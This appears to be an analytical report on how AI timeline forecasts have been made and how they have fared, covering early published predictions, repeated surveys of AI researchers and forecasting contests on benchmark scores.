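Armstrong published the data and, in *AI timeline prediction data*, encouraged readers to produce their own estimates. AI Impacts did so in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some missing predictions, which left 65. For each one, it recorded the earliest year by which the predictor implied that AI was more likely than not, and the latest year by which they implied that it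 was less likely than not. The median was 2037 for the first date and 2033 for the second, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's coding. The mean was much less stable because a few very distant dates dominate it. It rose from 2040 in the original data to 2046 after the edits and 2067 under the new coding. Since coding alone can move the median by seven years, small differences between groups or decades in this record mean little.

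### The cluster around twenty years

Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The rest are widely scattered, and experts' predictions commonly differ by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster at 16 to 25 years weak evidence that experts prefer to predict AI that far ahead.

The evidence that predictions cluster 15 to 25 years ahead is weaker than the number in that range suggests, because Armstrong settled on the range after seeing the data. Armstrong's blog post *AI timeline predictions* (2012) tested the stereotype that people always put new technologies 20 to 30 years away. The histogram did not fit that stereotype well, but it did fit a range of 15 to 25 years, which became the claim in the paper. Almost any uneven set of numbers has a peak, and a range drawn around it will look like a preference. AI Impacts' *Accuracy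 of AI Predictions* (2015) also finds weak evidence of a cluster near twenty years and little evidence that a bias causes it.

### Experts and non-experts

Armstrong and Sotala compared 62 predictions by experts with 33 by journalists, writers and other amateurs. The two groups' distributions were almost identical, with 34% of the experts' predictions and 39% of the amateurs' putting human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. If expertise made no difference to the dates, readers would have little reason to prefer the experts' forecasts.

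The data in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) had no column for expertise. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, worked out that the study had instead used a column recording how each prediction was made, and had treated the entry "expert authority" as meaning that the predictor was an expert. That entry seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and amateurs who relied on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had it. As a result, the journalist Brad Darrach was counted as an expert and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was not. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others were counted as experts for some predictions and as non-experts for others. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

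AI Impacts regrouped the predictors, separating researchers working on AGI from other AI researchers. Armstrong then calculated how often each group predicted that human-level AI was 10 to 25 years away and how often it predicted more than 75 years.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median date, predictions before 2000 | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Wait of 10–25 years | Wait over 75 years |
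|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | none | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 1988 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2036 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |
| All | 41 | 2024 | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different, with AGI researchers and futurists expecting AI soonest, other AI researchers about two decades later, and outsiders later still. The samples are very small, especially before 2000, when the record has seven predictions from AI researchers, eight from futurists and three from others. Even so, the data no longer support the original finding, though they don't show that any group was more accurate.

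### Predictions that had already failed

By 2012, the predicted date had passed for 15 of the 95 predictions. Their lead times were distributed much like those of the whole set, so Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictions probably contained the same errors.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects to Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion because short predictions fail first. For example, if three people in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000 had predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years respectively, six of the nine predictions would have failed by 2012. Those six would have an average wait of 16.7 years, compared with 20 years for all nine, even though people made the same predictions each time. If failed predictions look the same as the full set, the later predictions must have been different from the earlier ones, which is nearly the opposite of what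 Armstrong and Sotala concluded.

Comparing old and new predictions directly avoids the problem. AI Impacts found a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a prediction and its lead time, and the difference between the distributions before and after 2000 could easily be due to chance. So Armstrong and Sotala may have been right that lead times had hardly changed, even though their argument does not establish it. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so a trend would be hard to detect.

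All six predictions made before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away, 30 years being the median wait across all the predictions. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. The evidence is weaker than this suggests if the analysts chose 1980 as the dividing line after looking at the data.

### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

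A popular explanation for the predicted dates is that people hope to be alive when the technology arrives. In 1993 Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave a talk about people who had publicly predicted that humans would upload their minds into computers. She compared their predicted dates with the years they would turn seventy. The two reportedly matched in every case, but Maes did not keep the data.

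Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, turned this observation and a similar one by the journalist Joel Garreau into the Maes-Garreau law. The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point* states the law as follows: most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly's own collection of predictions modestly supports this. He assumed that everyone would live to 100, and half of the predictions then placed the singularity, the point at which superhuman AI transforms the world, before the predictor's death.

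Armstrong and Sotala tested a stricter version, in which people predict AI near the end of their lives. They could estimate the predictor's date of death for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of that date. In the discussion below Armstrong's post, Sotala also checked Kelly's looser version, assuming that people live to 80. Of 65 predictions, 31 put AI within the predictor's lifetime and 34 did not. For each person's earliest prediction alone, the figures were 19 and 27.

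Sotala listed the gap between AI's predicted arrival and expected death for 37 people. The median gap is only two years, but this is weak evidence for the law because middle-aged people who expect AI in a few decades will produce a median near zero whatever their motives. The individual gaps also vary widely, from AI arriving 41 years before death to 184 years after it. The relation between age and predicted wait is a better test. If people predicted AI for the end of their lives, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of about 50 years and a 60-year-old a wait of about 20. AI Impacts found almost no relation, with a correlation of −0.017.

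The law may still hold for the predictions about uploading that Maes studied. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that uploading could save a person from death fairly directly, whereas human-level AI by itself would not, so wishful thinking would be more likely to influence predictions about uploading.

### Who gets into the record

Even if every prediction were coded perfectly, the sample would be biased because people choose whether to publish their predictions. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in two hundred. MIRI acknowledged that its database probably has this bias.

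The way researchers collect predictions can add to the bias. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of a bet between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a computer would pass for human in conversation (the Turing test) by 2029. The database included Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction but left out Kapor's "no". It also contained several 70-year predictions from a group who had apparently chosen between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The 70-year figure came from the question, and only the people who chose the earliest option were counted.

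People who said that AI was impossible gave no date, so they too are missing from the data. Armstrong noticed that no prediction in the data from before the 1990s had a lead time above fifty years, and that later sceptics seemed more inclined to say "in a century or two" than "never". Such a change makes the average predicted date later, even though the sceptics have become more open to the possibility of AI.

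Published predictions can leave out the views of more cautious researchers. In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would reach adult human intelligence. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* (Sotala, 2013) reports that 17 of the 63 respondents chose twenty years or less, 20 chose fifty years, and 26 chose more than fifty. They were far more cautious than the six people who published dates before 1980. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) noted that almost three-quarters of the respondents' predictions had not yet been proved wrong. The fifty-year predictions expired in 2022, leaving only the 26 longer ones. The survey offered no choice between twenty and fifty years, so the median answer of fifty may overstate how long respondents expected to wait.

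AI Impacts estimated the effect of publication by comparing seven later surveys with public statements from similar people. The median dates in the surveys were often later than those in the statements, by as much as 23 years, but one was two years earlier. AI Impacts put the typical bias at less than a decade.

Career choice may matter more, because people who think AI is achievable soon are more likely to work on it, and AI researchers make most of the predictions. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* uses the gaps between groups to suggest that this makes the combined predictions too early by something on the order of decades. That estimate is less certain, because the gaps may also reflect knowledge that AGI researchers had and others did not.

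### What a constant lead time can show

The mix of people making predictions changed over time, which could create false revisions. A constant selection would only have biased the dates. The data contain no predictions by AGI researchers before 2000, but AGI researchers made 13 of the 41 predictions from then on. The groups' dates also moved differently. The futurists' median stayed near 2030, so the wait they predicted became shorter, while the AI researchers' median moved from 1988 to 2051.

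The average predicted wait can therefore stay the same even if every individual's wait changes. Suppose one person predicts in 1995 that human-level AI will arrive in 2030, and repeats that prediction in 2010, when a newcomer predicts 2060. The average wait is 35 years on both occasions, although the first person's wait has fallen from 35 years to 20.

Muehlhauser judged from a chart of published predictions and surveys that the median predicted date had moved later by about one year per calendar year, leaving the predicted wait roughly constant. He proposed that people with no idea when a technology will arrive may habitually choose a date 10 to 50 years away, because an earlier date seems implausible without a clear path to the technology and a later one seems overconfident.

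Asking the same people again would show whether the constant wait came from a changing group of forecasters. Their median dates would still not distinguish habit from belief in a constant hazard, meaning an unchanging yearly chance that AI arrives, because both would push the dates back in the same way. Asking for probabilities as well could help. Someone who assumes a constant hazard and gives a median wait of 20 years should see a 16% chance of AI within five years, while someone who habitually picks a date that feels comfortably distant might find that figure far too high.

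The 2012 data can't support a comparison of people's earlier and later forecasts, because few people appear more than once and AI Impacts removed many of the repeats. Removing repeats makes sense for measuring the spread of opinion, but it discards the revisions. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012, so many of the predictions probably shared sources and assumptions.

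I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, is one of the few who left a series of dates, which Muehlhauser collected.

| Year of prediction | What Good expected | Date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain, if built within 100 years | About 1979, range 1972–1989 | 20 years |
| 1962 | Machines that cause an explosive development in science | 1978 | 16 years |
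| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", better than any person at all intellectual work | More likely than not before the century's end | At most about 35 years |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, plus or minus 10 years | 24 years |

Between 1962 and 1970, Good's predicted date moved 16 years later, twice as far as it would have moved if the predicted wait had stayed constant. The 1962 forecast was also far too early. By 2026 the wait had lasted 64 years, so the forecast's lead-time ratio is at most 0.25. But Good changed the wording of the target, and the 1965 statement gives only an upper limit on the date, so even in this series no two forecasts are directly comparable.

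In later work, comparable people answer comparable questions at several points in time. Researchers have repeated surveys of the AI field since 2016, and *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* tracks how named forecasters revise their predicted dates.

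## Surveys of AI researchers repeated between 2016 and 2024

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about human-level AI. Another group ran a similar survey in 2019. These surveys avoid several faults of the early published predictions. The organisers decide whom to ask, so the results depend less on who wants to publish a prediction. They also define the milestone and ask for probabilities. Most of the questions stay the same, so the surveys are close to the same forecast repeated at five origins.

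The main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents instead answer a question about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude work where being human is an advantage, such as jury service.

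| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI wording | HLMI median | FAOL median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | About 2136 |
| September 2019 to March 2020 | 296 authors from the same two conferences | 20% | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 | – |
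| June–August 2022 | 738 authors from the same two conferences | 17% | As in 2016 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | 15% | As in 2016 | 2047 | 2116 |

The fifth survey, in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". One of the survey's narrower questions, about unsolved problems in mathematics, has already been answered.

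### Six steady years

Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI median moved one year earlier, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 38. If respondents had named the same number of years in both surveys, or had believed in a constant yearly chance of arrival, the 2022 median would have been 2067. Early published predictions had drifted later in roughly this way. The surveyed researchers, as a group, kept nearly the same date, as people do when they extrapolate a trend and progress matches their expectations.

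The one-year revision is not meaningful, because small changes to AI Impacts' code and data cleaning were enough to move the 2022 median from 2059 to 2060. FAOL forecasts were also much less stable than HLMI forecasts. The paper on the 2016 survey reported a median of about 120 years, or around 2136, for the automation of all jobs, and the 2022 median was nearly thirty years later.

### Changed minds and changed samples

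A median can stay steady even when individuals revise their forecasts, if the revisions cancel out or different people answer each survey. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) checked for this by recontacting all 352 respondents from 2016. Eighty-four replied, and the researchers could match 49 usable answers to the same people's earlier ones. In 2016, this group of 49 forecast HLMI for 2062. About three and a quarter years later, they forecast it for 2076, so their expected wait had grown from 46 years to 57.

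With only 49 people, the 14-year shift was not statistically significant. It still weakens the case that individual researchers had stable views, because this was the only group surveyed twice, and its forecasts moved by more than the 2023 revision and in the opposite direction.

Zhang and colleagues based their conclusion that forecasts were stable on the much larger new sample, which had a median of 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 data when they averaged both sets of answers the same way. But they had changed the definition for the new respondents. Doing 90% of paid tasks better than the median worker is easier than doing every task better and more cheaply, so forecasts for the new milestone should have been earlier. Respondents asked the original question might therefore have given a later date than the 2016 sample, as the 49 did. This inference depends on researchers adjusting their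 answers to the definition, and the gap between HLMI and FAOL gives some reason to doubt that they do. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the 2019 survey reworded or altered many of the questions.

Nobody has published a comparable panel for 2022 and 2023. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 survey also drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that the wider sample had no notable effect on opinion.

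Non-response is harder to rule out. One reader commented on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a summary of the results, that 15% is a low response rate and that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey. Most groups responded at similar rates, and 15% is not unusually low for the field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a larger survey with a rate of 4%. If the same kinds of people decline every time, the bias affects each forecast but largely cancels out of the revision between them. The revision would be misleading only if the mix of respondents had changed. It could have changed, because ChatGPT and two widely signed open letters on AI safety appeared between the two surveys.

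### The revision of 2023

In the fourteen months between the two surveys, by AI Impacts' count, the median forecast moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL. The FAOL median moved by more years because it was further away. The expected wait shrank by almost the same proportion for both, from 38 years to 24 (37%) for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 (35%) for FAOL.

The revision looks smaller when expressed in probabilities. In 2022 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A constant yearly chance with the same median would reach 10% in 2028, so it is a fair approximation for the first half of the curve. It implies a 37% chance of HLMI by 2047. The 2023 forecast for 2047 was 50%, about 13 percentage points higher. This increase is a reasonable response to a year that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, although it does not show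 that the 2022 forecast had been reasonable.

### From three answers to one date

Half the respondents get fixed probabilities and estimate how many years it will take for the chance that HLMI has arrived to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get fixed years and estimate the probability that HLMI will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For FAOL, the longest period is 50 years.) Either way, each respondent provides three pairs of a year and a probability.

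The analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. They use the gamma distribution, a skewed curve that starts at zero and has two adjustable parameters, a shape k and a scale θ. If the person gives probability p_i for x_i years, the analysts choose the k and θ that minimise

Σ (p_i − F(x_i; k, θ))², summed over the three points,

where F is the fitted probability of arrival within x_i years. Finally, they average the n fitted curves at each year,

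F̄(x) = (F₁(x) + F₂(x) + … + F_n(x)) / n,

and the headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

A gamma distribution has two parameters, so it can't always fit a respondent's three points exactly. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gives 99.98%. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor. The distribution also has to reach 100% eventually, so it misrepresents anyone who thinks HLMI may never arrive.

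Bad fits have little effect on the combined result. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points, the average hardly changed. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and the worst errors were at the 10% and 90% points rather than the 50% point.

The choice of averaging method has a larger effect. Suppose three respondents each assume a constant yearly chance of reaching a milestone, with median waits of 10, 20 and 200 years. If analysts take the median probability at each year, the combined curve reaches 50% after 20 years and 80% after 46. If they take the mean, as AI Impacts does, it reaches 50% after about 25 years but does not reach 80% until year 150, because the most sceptical respondent's low probabilities reduce the mean. Taking the mean of the years instead of the probabilities would be worse. In 2023 the mean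 answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

Adamczewski also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, reasoning that both questions are about when machines will be able to do everything people do.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
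| HLMI and FAOL pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

This reanalysis gives a FAOL median of 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116. Pooling accounts for nearly all of the shift from 2047 to 2073, because Adamczewski's curves and averaging give medians very similar to the published ones when applied to each question separately. The choice between the mean and the median affects the early and late parts of the curve more than the middle. Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was an improvement and only moderate confidence in pooling, so 2073 is better read as a sensitivity test than as a correction.

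Respondents also disagreed widely, which the pooled curve doesn't show. On automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, many answers are near zero, many are near 100%, and few are near the average. The researchers don't seem to have realised how much they disagreed. When asked how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot".

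### Wording against news

The question's wording shifts the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more than a year of AI progress did. In 2023, respondents who were given fixed probabilities put HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given fixed years put it 34 years away. AI Impacts assigns the two versions at random, so differences between respondents cannot explain the gap. The published median weights both versions equally, which is sensible when nobody knows which is more accurate.

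| Change | Effect on the median date |
|---|---|
| HLMI, 2016 survey to 2022 survey | 1 year earlier |
| HLMI 2022, revised code and data cleaning | 1 year later |
| HLMI, 2022 survey to 2023 survey | 13 years earlier |
| HLMI 2023, fixed years instead of fixed probabilities | 17 years later |
| HLMI 2023, after pooling with FAOL | 26 years later |
| FAOL, 2022 survey to 2023 survey | 48 years earlier |
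| FAOL instead of HLMI in 2023 | 69 years later |

The 69-year gap between FAOL and HLMI is strange because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every occupation too, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Yet the FAOL median was more than sixty years later in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues suggest several possible explanations, but the surveys do not show which is right. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question comes after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may make automation seem harder. People may also associate occupations with physical work, or answer about adoption despite the instructions.

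Articles that report a median forecast from the 2023 survey usually give only the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported the HLMI or FAOL median. Six gave only HLMI, and one gave both.

Despite this sensitivity, the 2023 revision is probably real. A constant framing effect cancels out when the organisers repeat the same questions and weight them equally. Even the framing that produced the later forecast in 2023 gave 34 years, which is shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so reweighting the framings could not remove the whole change. For FAOL, the researchers tested the fixed-probabilities answers separately and found that a difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.005). These surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers' forecasts moved earlier after 2022 than that HLMI will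 arrive around 2047.

### Forecasts of narrower tasks

The surveys also ask about individual tasks for AI, from folding laundry to proving theorems. The 2023 survey included 39 tasks, 32 of which had also appeared in 2016 and 2022 with only minor edits. Each respondent gave estimates for about four tasks, which produced around 250 estimates per task. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to.

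Between 2022 and 2023, the median dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier by 1.0 years on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. This is much smaller than the 13-year change in HLMI, but most of the tasks were also expected much sooner. Because fourteen months passed between the surveys, a date that moved one year earlier was about 2.2 years closer. For a task seven years away in 2022, that cuts the time remaining by 31%, not far from the proportional falls for HLMI and FAOL.

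Forecasts for individual tasks moved much more. The original paper on the 2016 survey gave 2049 as the date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller. Zhang and colleagues, who averaged answers differently, give 2059 for the same survey and 2034 for their own in 2019, and suggest that advances in language models may explain the change. The Decoder reported about 2038 for the 2022 survey and about 2030 for 2023. The two groups' methods give dates ten years apart for the 2016 survey, so the move from 2034 to 2038 may not reflect any change in opinion. The large fall after 2016 is harder to dismiss, and the HLMI median stayed near 2060 while it happened. Researchers apparently thought language models had brought this difficult task decades closer, but not that AI would master all tasks sooner.

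Some tasks now have outcomes. The table uses the lead-time ratio, the forecast wait divided by the actual wait.

| Task | Survey | Median date | Achieved | Error | Lead-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school essay that would get high marks | 2016 | 2026 | Late 2022, with ChatGPT | 4 years too late | About 1.5 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2023 | 2045 | September 2026 at the latest | At least 19 years too late | At least 7.5 |
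| Solve a long-standing unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | September 2026 | 24 years too late | About 9 |
| The same | December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 | About 28 years too late | About 17 |

The achievement dates are open to argument. A strict grader might date the essay task to GPT-4's release in 2023, which would reduce the error by a year. Other tasks have no obvious achievement date. Respondents in 2023 gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, and that it could compose a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new work. But a model might build one working site and fail on the next, and whether listeners can identify the song depends on who is listening. AI Impacts kept all the original tasks in later surveys, whether or not its researchers thought AI had already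 achieved them. This makes the surveys easier to compare, but some respondents may have given future dates for tasks AI could already do.

### The Millennium Prize problems

The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. According to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the median estimate in the December 2024 survey was that AI would not solve an unsolved problem of this kind until about 2054. AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

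The forecast's median date is too late under any plausible scoring rule. The institute waits at least two years after publication before considering an award, so a rule that counts a problem as solved only when the prize is paid would delay the date to late 2028 or beyond. An award in late 2028 would still come about 26 years before the median date. The survey's own definition makes the error slightly larger, because it counts a task as feasible once a laboratory could complete it within a year, and that may have been possible well before September 2026.

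The forecast also moved later between the last two surveys, from 2050 to 2054. Researchers expected to wait 27 years in 2023 and about 29 years in December 2024, while the actual wait fell from almost three years to less than two. Different people answered the two surveys, and a four-year difference in such a distant forecast could be noise, but the researchers as a group showed no sign of anticipating the solution.

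Respondents whose median was 28 years away could still have thought an early solution possible. If their combined forecast implied a roughly constant yearly chance of a solution, with a median wait of 29 years, it gave about a 4% probability of a solution by September 2026. On the same assumption, the 2023 forecast gave about 7%. Events given a 4% probability sometimes happen even when forecasters are well calibrated, so a single outcome can't prove that these respondents were badly calibrated. It is still strong evidence against their forecast relative to one that gave, say, 40%, because the second forecast made the outcome ten times as likely.

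Other forecasters did little better. Todd, who also belongs to the LEAP panel of AI forecasters, had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that needed a new insight. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted the advance.

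The failures of the three mathematics forecasts in the table are related, because the same advance in mathematical ability brought both publishable theorems and solutions to famous problems. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture in theoretical computer science, that same month.

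The 2023 survey's mathematics forecast is also inconsistent with its forecast for HLMI, the point at which machines would do every task better than people. The median date for solving a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics was 2050, three years after the median for HLMI. Research mathematics is one of the tasks HLMI covers, so its date should not be later. The questions had different formats and went to different random groups, which may explain the discrepancy. But since the two forecasts are inconsistent, correcting the mathematics date from 2050 to 2026 would not show how much to change the HLMI date.

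The table also includes only tasks that AI has achieved, which makes the forecasts look later than they were. Respondents to the 2016 survey forecast truck driving for 2027 and retail sales work for 2031, and both dates could still prove too early.

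## Forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 of test scores and a mathematics gold medal

The surveys mostly asked researchers about dates that are still to come. In 2021 and 2022, two projects asked forecasters to predict the scores that AI would reach on particular tests within a few years, which are easier to check. Many of the forecasters had good track records, and they gave probability distributions as well as single numbers.

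### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, paid for a contest on Hypermind, a site where experienced forecasters compete for prize money. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would achieve on each of four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the tests were MATH, which contains competition problems for high-school students, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice questions from high-school to postgraduate exams. The other two covered video recognition and the recognition of images altered to fool the model.

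| Test | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. With four independent and well-calibrated intervals, the chance of at least two misses is about 5%. The forecasts of MATH scores for later years were also far too low.

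| Date | Median forecast in August 2021 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | At least 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% (range about 40–60%) | At least 94.8% |

*What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asked users of Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, to predict the highest score on that dataset as of 1 January 2025. The result was 94.8%. The users' combined forecast finished at 95%, but they could revise it until the question closed, so the close match is weak evidence of foresight.

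These score forecasts also imply date forecasts. A record score can only rise, so the day the median forecast passes 50.3% is also the median date for reaching 50.3%. In the Hypermind forecasts, that day was around the end of May 2025. AI reached that score on 30 June 2022, almost three years earlier, so the lead-time ratio is about 4.3.

The size of the first miss depended on when Google published the results of Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google happened to publish them on the day the forecasts fell due, and until then the record on MATH was about 7%. A day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about six points too high. But later models repeated Minerva's high score, and the forecast for June 2023 was 49 points too low.

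Neither low pay nor Hypermind's software explains the MATH result well, though Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The payout averaged only about $20 per question, and the software limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 90% chance that 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit, though he thought the limit might have made the difference on MMLU. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast with no such limit. In that forecast, 50.3% was around the 75th percentile for 2026, four years later.

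The forecasters had some reason to expect slow progress. The researchers who created MATH, including Steinhardt, had written that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew and that better algorithms would be needed. Steinhardt found the forecast of 52% for 2025 surprisingly high. A reader of the results suggested that the forecasters should have looked at how scores on new tests usually change, and gave the example of LAMBADA, an earlier language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader admitted to making this point in hindsight, and one example picked afterwards can't show how quickly scores usually rise.

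### Asking again after the miss

In the summer of 2022, Metaculus asked a new crowd to forecast MMLU scores, in *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, because the first result had fallen far outside Hypermind's intervals. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared the new forecasts for June 2023 with the results, which were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU.

Steinhardt's own forecasts, dated 17 July 2022, did well. The MATH result of 69.6% was at his 41st percentile, so his median was slightly higher. Eleven months earlier, the Hypermind crowd's median for the same target date had been 21%. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd expected slightly more progress than he did, and he judged its forecasts a little better than his own.

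Hypermind's forecasters had until 14 August, a month longer. The MATH result fell within their range, but they missed again on MMLU, where the result was 14 points above their July median of 72.5%, a larger error than the year before. Steinhardt criticised that median at the time because combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74.2%. One reader wondered whether some of these forecasts were left over from 2021. If so, part of the error came from people who never revised their forecasts.

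Steinhardt had also published his reasons, so readers can check whether he was right by luck. He had listed likely sources of improvement on MATH, including larger models, a better balance between model size and training data, and better step-by-step reasoning. He later attributed most of the gain to versions of these, with about eight points coming from training a model on its own correct worked solutions. He had forgotten that larger models are usually trained on more data too. This is a good record for two questions, though he made the assessment himself.

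*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the same material: machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The evidence for improvement is weak. For the first year, Steinhardt had only his own impressions and conversations with colleagues. The second year's experts had chosen to enter a tournament and make formal forecasts, and he thought that selection and greater effort might explain why they looked better.

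### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Those experts were taking part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists who had done very well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and the rest were experts on AI, biological weapons, nuclear war and other dangers.

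*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone and then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone could argue and revise again. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the rules gave participants an incentive to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasts closed on 31 October.

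Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. New results had more effect on the forecasts of test scores. In the first stage, around July, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50.3% by the end of June. Steinhardt thinks many of them either hadn't heard of Minerva or had run out of time. Their final forecasts, mostly from October, were much higher. One participant cited the outcome of the Hypermind contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

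The final forecasts were still too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 accuracy study, summarised in its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcomes. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages. The last row concerns AI's gold-level performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students.

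| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

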